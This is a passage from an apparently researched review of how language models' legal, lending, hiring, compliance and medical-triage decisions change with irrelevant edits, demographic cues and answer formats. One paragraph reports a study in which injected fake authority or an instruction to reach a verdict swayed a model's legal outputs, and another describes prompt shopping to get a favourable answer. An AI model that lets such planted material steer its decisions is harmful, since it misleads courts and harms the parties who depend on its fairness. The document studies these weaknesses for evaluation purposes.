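In another experiment, seven models received the European Union legislation needed to answer a question and then a subtly falsified version of it. GPT-OSS 120B answered 92.5% of the questions correctly with the genuine text and 13.4% with the falsified one. In one case, the falsified text made a new fishing regulation appear to cover herring as well as saithe, another fish. A lawyer given the same altered regulation might well have been misled too, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence about the danger of bad source documents than about irrelevant features. The problem was also not specific to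 law, since four of the seven models scored lower on medical questions than on legal ones when given falsified material.

### Defendants, sympathy and pressure

Models do not reliably ignore legally irrelevant traits of defendants. Chen and colleagues cite *LLMs on Trial*, a judicial-fairness evaluation by Hu and colleagues, as showing that models acting as judges are inconsistent and biased across demographic, substantive and procedural factors. Procedural factors include the level of the court and whether the trial is public. Because the problem spans several kinds of factors, a simple fix, such as deleting the defendant's ethnicity from the file, is less likely to be enough. The finding does not show how often a trait would reverse a verdict, or how much of the inconsistency is random variation between repeated runs.

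The framing of a case seems to matter less when the law is clear. *Judge AI* (2026), a study of models deciding appeals, varied both the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. When precedent called for upholding the lower court's decision, the newer models almost always upheld it, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, whereas sympathy did influence human judges. The models' decisions varied more when precedent called for a reversal. The study suggests that the models lean towards upholding decisions, as most real appeal courts do. That tendency could partly explain why sympathy seemed to have little effect on them, just as some models in the insurance study gave one verdict whatever the scenario.

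Deliberate attempts to sway the model have a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Chinese criminal cases and asked which statutes applied. They then added material that should have made no difference, such as fabricated legal authority, irrelevant expert opinions or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 named the same set of statutes as before in only 6% of cases. A version that checked its conclusions with a logic solver named the same set in 26%.

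The 6% measures the effect of edits the researchers designed as attacks, so it is not a rate for ordinary variation in wording. Adding or dropping a single statute from the list was enough to count as a change. The figure is also not adjusted for changes that occur when the same prompt is run again. It matters most where someone with a stake in the outcome writes part of the prompt, as the parties to a lawsuit do when a court's model processes their filings.

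### Different answers to the same question

Models also give contradictory answers to the same prompt. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model changed the names and condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The researchers then asked three models 20 times per case which side should win, with the randomness setting at zero.

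| Model | Cases in which the 20 answers were not all the same |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

The researchers also ran o1 itself on 50 of the cases, though they could not set its randomness to zero. It gave conflicting answers in 14.

These percentages are higher than the repeat noise, which is how often two runs disagree. If 19 answers favour one side and 1 the other, the case counts as unstable in the table, but two runs picked at random would disagree only 10% of the time, compared with 53% for a 10–10 split. The repeat noise must therefore be between 4% and 23% for GPT-4o, 5% and 27% for Gemini, and 1% and 6% for Claude.

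If a researcher reworded these cases and GPT-4o's verdict changed in 15% of matched pairs, variation between repeated runs of the same prompt could account for all of those changes.

A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. In one commercial speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to the case of a Virginia judge who lost his post for settling a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Either parent might have had a good case, but the judge still owed them a reasoned decision.

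### The argument for using models anyway

Defenders of model-assisted interpretation only need to show that models improve on what courts do now, even if the models are not perfectly stable. Eric Martínez makes this argument in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), using terms from decided US cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the terms, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view, as Purushothama and colleagues report. Judges and lawyers often disagreed with laypeople too, and Martínez concludes that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do.

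The 83% is the same as GPT-4's best score on the insurance scenarios, so the two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about the standard for judging the tool. Purushothama and colleagues argue that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Martínez compares the tool with the court, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to use a model. But a judge who has a score for one wording of the question still knows little about what another wording would have produced.

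Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested models on a contract question with a known answer, in response to the objection that nobody can check a model's interpretation because a disputed contract has no agreed correct reading. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated and asked people and models to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. Different models, prompted in different ways, consistently gave the same answer. When the researchers rewrote a contract to favour the other party, the predictions changed accordingly, so the models were not simply repeating standard terms.

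This is the best evidence that models can extract something useful from a contract, and it counts against the view that their answers are arbitrary. It is less direct evidence about words like "landscaping", because a hidden term has a definite answer that the rest of the contract often points to. Models would probably be more consistent on hidden terms than on borderline meanings. Accuracy also fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen an unusual term. The lawyers did even worse on those terms, but contracts that end up in court may be unusual more often than other contracts.

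### Why flips are harder to interpret in hard cases

In the medical studies, researchers could usually tell from physicians' majority view which of two conflicting answers was wrong. Hard legal cases lack this check, because a model that sides with the dissenter in a two-to-one appeal decision has not necessarily made a mistake. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran on all 500 cases agreed with the court only 46 to 54% of the time.

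When a model gives two verdicts nearly equal probability, a tiny shift, say from 51% to 49%, can also change its answer. Tests with many close cases will therefore produce higher flip rates than tests with mostly easy ones, so their rates are not comparable. A flip is much stronger evidence of a fault in a clear case than in a close one, where it may reflect real uncertainty about the law.

In a close case, though, a steady answer is not the ideal, because a model with a flip rate of zero could hide a disagreement that a poll of 100 people would reveal. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how models often settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. A judge who sees only that meaning may never consider the others. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found some evidence of this narrowing in the answers that models and people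 gave to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less, and they leaned towards governments and companies.

A model would do better to say that a close case is close. Even in a close case, an answer that flips is not an acceptable basis for a decision. If the order of "yes" and "no" determines whether an insurer pays, two customers with the same claim can get different results for no legal reason, even if either result would have been defensible on its own.

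### How a party could exploit a flip

A lawyer can try several versions of a question and show the court only the one that helps, a practice critics call prompt shopping. In the insurance study, GPT-4 gave both verdicts at least once across the nine wordings in 133 of 138 scenarios (96%), so someone free to choose the wording could have produced support for either side in those disputes. Often this would have required one of the odder questions, such as whether the model disagrees that the customer is covered, and an alert opponent would notice. But Waldon and colleagues, in an earlier study that Purushothama and colleagues describe, obtained contrary answers by subtly editing Newsom's own two questions.

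Because the model's answers vary between runs, an even simpler method is to repeat the identical question until it gives the desired answer. On half of the split appeals, Gemini 1.5 Pro would eventually have sided with whichever party the lawyer represented. The lawyer could then present only the favorable run, and its transcript would contain nothing suspicious.

Arbel and Hoffman propose that contracts include "Choice of Model" clauses and that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence, open to challenge. Such a clause would stop each side from picking a model that favours it, but it would also have to fix the prompt's wording and the number of runs. Allowing challenges is the stronger safeguard, because an opponent can reword the question and show the court how the answers vary. That safeguard is missing when a judge consults a chatbot in private, or when an insurer uses one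 to reject a claim without telling the customer what it asked.

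## Do names, neighbourhoods and wording change lending, hiring and compliance decisions?

US mortgage lenders have to record why they denied an application, using nine standard codes such as "collateral" and "credit history". Researchers can therefore compare a model's reasons as well as its decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models. Three denied more applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents, even though the applicants' finances were identical. The fourth made almost the same decisions regardless of neighbourhood but gave different reasons depending on the neighbourhood.

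### Identical finances in different neighbourhoods

The researchers started with real home loan applications from 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. All of them came from census tracts with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, and lenders had denied every one. For each application, the researchers looked for a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with an income level within 10%. They dropped applications without a match, which left 8,373 pairs.

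The prompt gave the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). It also gave the tract's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area. Only these two tract figures differed within a pair. For example, a tract with 80% minority residents and 90% of the area's typical income might be paired with one at 20% and 93%. Because tract income also varied, the pairs don't completely isolate race, though such small income differences probably explain little of the result.

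Four small open models judged both versions of each application under four prompts, for 267,936 evaluations in total. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B date from 2024, and Llama-Open-Finance-8B is a later version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted for finance. The table shows how much more often each model denied the minority-tract version, in percentage points averaged over 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

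| Model | No added instruction | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "Comply with fair-lending law" | "You are a fair-lending examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from these tracts as originally filed, and 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from White tracts. For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, estimates a racial gap of 1 to 2 percentage points in real lenders' denials after accounting for observable risk.

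Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but all count towards the flip rate, so the flip rate is at least as large as the gap. Llama-3.1-8B's decision therefore changed in at least 12% of pairs on average. Random variation between runs probably explains little of this, because the researchers ran the models with randomness switched off.

The gaps would probably be smaller in ordinary lending. Lenders had denied all of these applications, so many were presumably close cases, where the decision changes more easily. The prompt also left out the credit score, savings and length of employment. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model with so little information may give more weight to the neighbourhood.

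### What the reasons revealed

Mistral-7B would have passed an audit of approval rates alone, but its reasons for denial differed between neighbourhoods. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic tract in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It cited "other" in 51.3% of the original denials and 7.7% of the White-tract ones. An applicant told they have too much debt can pay some of it off or dispute the figure, but "other" gives them nothing to act on. US rules also require lenders to give specific reasons.

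The other models had different patterns. In the same New York comparison, Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral for 39.7% of the original denials and 25.4% of the White-tract denials, even though the loan-to-value ratio was the same. The finance model cited credit history for 52.6% of denials in Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% in the matched White tracts. The prompt contained no information about credit history, so the model invented this reason for both groups, which would be unacceptable even if the rates were equal.

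There is only weak evidence that the models had learned how lenders think. Their reasons overlapped little with those the real lenders had given, and for three of the models the overlap was slightly lower for the minority-tract version. The extra reasons were therefore mostly not ones the lender had cited.

A single denial letter would not reveal any of this, since "collateral" is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan. It shows up only when the two versions of the application are compared. Stated reasons can also conceal a bias that is clear from the decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models gave neutral-sounding justifications for hiring decisions that favoured one race or sex. An auditor therefore needs to compare both the decisions and the stated reasons.

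### Instructions to be fair

As the table shows, none of the three added instructions reduced the gap for every model. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood roughly halved its gap, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap.

Some instructions also made the reasons worse. Models cited "other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group without any instruction, and in 35 when instructed to comply with fair-lending law. Under that instruction, Qwen2.5-7B cited "other" in 68.1% of denials in Black tracts in Illinois, compared with 41.7% of the matched denials in White tracts, so the fact that it gave fewer reasons for the Black-tract denials may not be an improvement.

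The researchers put these instructions in a system message and used a chat format that the models were not trained on. This could have weakened the instructions, so the results are not a fair test of how well a lender could do with a properly configured system.

Instructions worked better in an earlier experiment. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. In April 2024 they asked GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. They then repeated the experiment with names or cities in place of a stated race. The table shows how much worse the outcome was for Black applicants, or for applicants with a typically Black name or a home in the city with the highest share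 of Black residents in the state.

| Signal of race | Fewer approvals (points) | Higher interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | not significant | 0.06 |

Stating that the applicant was Black lowered the approval rate about as much as taking 120 points off a White applicant's credit score. The approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points among applicants with low credit scores, which supports the suspicion that Agarwal's sample of denied applications overstates the average effect. All eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. But when they told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap shrank by about 60%.

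The two experiments' results may differ partly because GPT-4 Turbo was a more capable model. The cues also differed, since a city's name only suggests who lives there, while Agarwal's prompt stated the minority share as a number. Lenders don't need to give a model that number, so the field that produced the largest effect in either study would be easy to leave out. The address is harder to leave out, and neither study shows how a current model would respond to one.

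### Names on job applications

Hiring audits usually change only the applicant's name, and their results differ on which group benefits, partly because models have changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to give phone interviews to candidates for real US job postings, using 24,024 matched pairs of candidates per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women.

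Many more decisions changed than these gaps suggest. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Gao and colleagues did not compare two White names or two Black names with each other, so it is unclear how much of the 15% is due to race. Swapping any name for another might change almost as many decisions.

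The same model, Llama-3.1-8B, favoured Black names by 3 points in hiring but disfavoured minority neighbourhoods by 12 points in mortgage lending. A model that passes an audit in one of these fields, or even favours minority applicants there, could therefore discriminate against them in the other.

The details of a hiring prompt also affect how much bias models show. Karvonen and Marks tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, always with an instruction to avoid bias. With a simple prompt, the models treated candidates almost equally across race and gender. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

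More recent models appear to be less sensitive to names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points. When models ranked four applicants, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any name.

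This is the best evidence that current models mostly ignore names, but it does not rule out small effects. The study used only 12 basic applications in each field, and its ranking tests for lending and triage were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the size found in earlier work. Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-397B with far more applications and found a preference of about 1 point for Black names, which could matter to an employer that screens hundreds of thousands of people.

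### Salaries and advice

A model can favour women when choosing whom to interview and still suggest paying them less. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8% on average.

However, the male and female versions differed in more than the name. One man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead", while his female counterpart was an "understanding" professional and "people manager". An employer could reasonably treat some of these differences as relevant. The researchers therefore tested the gender markers and the descriptive wording separately in a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models. Changing only the name, title and pronouns from female to male raised the estimate by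 1.2 to 1.5% in three of the models. When the prompt described the model as a senior HR expert with fairness training, this change had a clear effect in only one model. The descriptive wording had an effect in every case.

A name should often be irrelevant to advice too, for instance when someone asks how much to offer for a car. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Keita and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which models' advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities across 42 prompt templates, and Black women's names fared worst. It also cites a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues in which bias was most pronounced in advice on salary negotiations and negligible in answers to benchmark questions. The results for hiring changed so much between generations of models that these findings on advice may not apply to current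 ones.

### What a name signals besides race

Researchers choose names that most people associate with one race, but a name can also suggest education, income, citizenship or, because names go in and out of fashion, age. Gao and colleagues controlled for age by giving both candidates in a pair the same one. Social class is harder to hold constant, because a model may associate a name with a particular class even when both résumés list the same schools. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, therefore treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for what names signal, not as facts about the applicants.

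Other cues also carry extra information. Karvonen and Marks signalled race by adding an affiliation with a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown or Emory. They matched the colleges roughly by region and academic standing, but acknowledge that a college still signals something about prestige and place. Using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." widened GPT-3.5's salary gap by about $500, but the model may have been responding to marital status rather than sex.

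An effect of names is therefore not necessarily an effect of race. This distinction matters more for a claim of racial discrimination than for whether the model is fit to use, because an applicant's presumed social class is no better a reason than race to reject a résumé. The mere presence of a name can also change the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored résumés with names lower than nameless copies, while others scored them higher.

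The ambiguity also matters when names have no effect, because the model may have ignored race or may not have inferred it from the names. In Bowen's experiment, names had less than a third of the effect of stating the applicant's race. A lender that tests only names could therefore miss the model's reaction to a neighbourhood, a dialect or a college.

### Money-laundering alerts and loan policies

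Compliance work usually involves deciding whether a case breaks a rule. Features irrelevant to that decision might include the order of equivalent transactions, the position of a document in a file or the writing style of the employee who prepared it.

Banks use software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering, and staff then sort through many false alarms. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a prototype that recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert and cites its evidence. They do not name the models they used. On synthetic data, the system escalated 75% of the suspicious alerts, and 53% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious.

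The researchers also removed important evidence to test whether the system's reasoning would change, which is close to a should-change edit. The system scored 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for a version without their added checks. They also describe a should-not-change edit, in which they reorder equivalent transactions and measure how often the decision stays the same. They report no result for it, so the published figures don't measure whether the system ignores irrelevant changes.

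Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested a system at Erste Bank in Austria that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check corporate loan files against the bank's lending policy. The system first turns the policy into a list of rules and then checks each file against every rule. In five runs of the first step, it extracted 34 to 36 rules, and 33 rules appeared in every run. In 11 real loan files, it flagged 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy, along with some that human reviewers had missed.

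The repeated runs measure something like repeat noise, but only for extracting the rules. Voboril reports no repeated runs of the checks and no tests with irrelevant edits. One of the two missed exceptions hints that leftover material can mislead the system. The file lacked covenants, the conditions a borrower must meet, but ended with a list of covenants from an older loan. The model could not tell which loan they belonged to and did not flag the omission. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, though real loan files probably contain a lot of leftover material.

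The legal studies provide some indirect evidence on questions about regulations. Superficial reformatting had little effect on average accuracy on Molfetta's exam questions, whereas rewording often reversed older models' verdicts in Purushothama's insurance disputes. The insurance disputes are more like compliance checks because the model has to apply a clause to a set of facts.

There is little evidence on compliance. Neither prototype has a published flip rate for irrelevant changes, so their sensitivity is unknown. Unlike a judge who types questions into a chatbot, a bank can use the same prompt for every case. It has much less control over the files, which many employees write and assemble. A bank would therefore learn more from tests that vary the order and style of the files than from tests that only reword the question.

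## Is the sensitivity in the model or in the test?

A flip rate depends on the test as well as the model. Researchers choose the form in which the model must answer, and a person or a program then turns the output into a decision such as "home care" or "covered". If the model gives the same advice for both versions of a prompt but the person or program misreads one of the answers, the pair counts as a flip. Some researchers argue that mistakes like this account for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

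### Rigid scoring

Many tests score answers in one of two rigid ways. Some search the model's answer for a fixed form, so they may mark "the second option" wrong because they accept only "B". Others compare how probable each listed option is as the model's next word, regardless of what it would write. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a study of medical models, includes this second method, picking whichever of the letters A to D is most probable. But if a chat model is about to begin its answer with "The diagnosis is", all four letters are unlikely as the next word, and the small differences between their probabilities may have little to do with the diagnosis it would have named.

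Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much apparent prompt sensitivity depends on the scoring method. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from six general benchmarks on science, mathematics, reading and facts. GPT-4o wrote 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer labels but not the questions. The researchers compared rigid scoring with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the correct answer and decided whether the response matched it in meaning.

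The largest difference was for Gemma-2 on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the lowest score probably didn't reflect the model's answers at all. Under the model judge, accuracy was about 90% and the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation across 12 templates, though 0.017 would fit.) The ranking of the four open models also varied much less between templates under the judge, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

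A good enough rule for marking answers can work as well as a model judge. When the researchers marked the mathematics questions with software that recognises equivalent expressions, accuracy was about as steady as under the model judge.

These results cast some doubt on two experiments described earlier, the study of nine ways to ask about insurance cover and the October 2026 comparison of 23 medical models. Both relied on the probabilities of listed answers, so some of the flips they found may come from the scoring. That can't explain the flips in the triage studies in which models wrote free-text advice to patients, but those studies have a different weakness because another model had to interpret the advice.

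### What human graders found

Hua's team also had people grade 3,600 answers. For each benchmark, they took 50 questions and one model's answers under all 12 templates. For 73% of questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. This share was lowest for a set of very hard science questions, at 52%, and highest for a set of short factual questions, at 88%.

Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But for the other 27% of questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though the researchers had switched off the models' randomness.

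That 27% counts the questions on which the 12 templates did not all give the same result, so it is higher than a flip rate, which compares only two versions of a question. The published figures allow a rough conversion. If one template out of 12 gives a different result, 11 of the 66 possible pairs disagree, or 17%. With at least that much disagreement on 27% of questions, two templates picked at random would differ in whether their answer was correct on at least about 5% of all questions. The published agreement score (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81) limits this to about 9%. The range of roughly 5 to 9% is close to the excess flip rates of 5 to 7 points that capital letters, stray spaces and typing errors caused in patients' messages, but it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

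Better scoring therefore removes the very large swings in average accuracy, but individual answers still change. Hua's result is more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for a patient who depends on one answer.

Grading mistakes are still common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports flaws in all six physics benchmarks that experts checked, including incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Such flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts audited. But they distort accuracy more than flip rates, because a wrong answer key is wrong for both versions of a matched pair.

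### The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health

The same question about scoring is at the centre of a dispute over ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which combined the patient's race and sex with or without another person's opinion of the illness, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and with or without an obstacle to care, such as limited insurance.

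Every response had to include one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

The finding that drew attention, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, comes from four vignettes describing two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The table, from the study's supplement, shows how many responses recommended less than emergency care.

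| Illness | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

These add up to 33 of 64 (52%), and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The researchers later ran four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. With both sets pooled, the under-triage rate would be 17%. The 52% is therefore good evidence of a problem with one asthma scenario but weak evidence about emergencies in general. One referee wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the system had not really faced 960 stress tests if the 16 variations hardly affected its answers.

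### Opinions, race and blood tests

Only one of the four features had a statistically significant effect. In the 30 vignettes for which physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels of urgency, another person's opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% CI 3.7 to 36.6), which makes this fourfold rise sound larger than it is. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5, and the published figure is higher because the statistical model accounts for differences between vignettes. The researchers sent each version only once, so they did not measure how often recommendations change when the same prompt is repeated. If 3.3% is a rough estimate of that rate, the excess is about 10 percentage points.

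The paper's abstract describes this as an effect of family or friends minimising symptoms. But the added statements included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changed recommendations became less urgent. Of the 32 that changed when an opinion was present, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often when the prompt contained an opinion (13.4% against 17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance. So outside opinions influenced close decisions, but the study gives little evidence that they put patients in danger.

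The absence of a significant effect of race or sex is not evidence of equal treatment. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, and the data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, it under-triaged four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a White patient, a difference that could easily arise by chance in so few responses. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the experiment could not have separated the effect of being Black from the effect of mentioning race.

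A less publicised result is harder to attribute to the answer format. In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient wrote about having thought of taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-line banner in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 versions that added normal results, such as a normal thyroid test. Normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer. The banner was separate from the lettered answer options, so no scorer had to interpret it, and a 16-to-0 split is far too large to be random variation between runs. In a different scenario, though, the banner appeared more often with test results (16 of 16) than without (7 of 16), so the flaw is that the banner was unpredictable rather than that test results always suppressed it.

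### Letters against free text

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a news site for British general practitioners. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues investigated that objection in two studies, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They used general models rather than ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

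The first study used 17 new scenarios and five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models replied freely to patient-style messages. The researchers kept the description of an asthma attack constant and changed only the form of the answer, with 25 runs of each form. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

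| Model | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A test that required models to answer with a letter would have led a hospital to reject three models that consistently gave the right advice in their own words. However, this is only one case, and another language model wrote it under a physician's direction.

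The second study repeated the experiment on all 60 original vignettes, and the effect reversed direction. It tested six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and the same Claude and Gemini models) in four formats. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient's message without adding or removing facts. A physician checked every rewrite, and the researchers replaced eight that changed the content or the apparent urgency.

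| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message | free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time the letter did better, especially in the emergencies. In the first study's asthma case, free text had produced emergency advice every time. In Ramaswamy's asthma case without test results, free text produced none in 12 attempts, and the letter did little better. Fraile Navarro's team had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but now says the evidence does not support this in general. The first study had changed several things at once, including the system prompt, and some of its patient messages left out measurements.

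### Was the free-text advice wrong?

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage in the four emergencies received a C, "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The two model judges chose C because the scale had no grade between that and "now", and their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

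Some of the apparent failures were therefore due to the scale. A physician reviewed a sample of 23 responses and rated 20 as clinically safe. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, and the dispute is partly about medicine. Three other physicians had classified the asthma attack as an emergency based on published guidelines, whereas the reviewer thought advice to be seen within 24 to 48 hours was defensible.

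The protocol also stopped the conversation after one message. About 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. In real use, the patient could reply. Only trials with real users can settle whether patients would reply accurately and follow the advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot fully separate sensitivity in the model from sensitivity in the test. The model wrote a new response for each format, so when it chose the letter D but its free text was scored as C, it may have given different advice, or the judges may have scored similar advice differently. Determining which happened would require scoring the same advice both ways.

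The counts show that the form of the answer had a larger effect than the wording of the case. When the message stayed the same but the answer changed from a letter to free text, 90 of 720 responses (12.5%) switched between acceptable and unacceptable, according to the first judge. When the answer remained a letter but a patient's message replaced the original prompt, 45 of 720 (6.3%) switched. Both figures include any changes that would have occurred from simply repeating the same prompt, and the second comparison also removed the original prompt's request for an explanation.

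One of their smaller experiments suggests that the model itself is sensitive. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the original prompt for ketoacidosis without laboratory results, unchanged. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions that left out another person's opinion, but in only one of the eight that included one. The answer format was the same in all 16, so it cannot explain the difference. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every version. The reaction to outside opinions that Ramaswamy found in close cases can therefore be much stronger in a clear emergency, depending on the model.

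Whether a format effect is a fault of the test also depends on how people will use the system. A consumer reads the whole answer, so requiring a letter is artificial. But a clinic might use software that sorts messages by the category a model selects. A model that writes "go to the emergency department" but selects C, a less urgent category, would then delay the patient's care. Rigid rules for processing the model's text would also cause real errors if a hospital's own software relied on them.

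### Inside three open models

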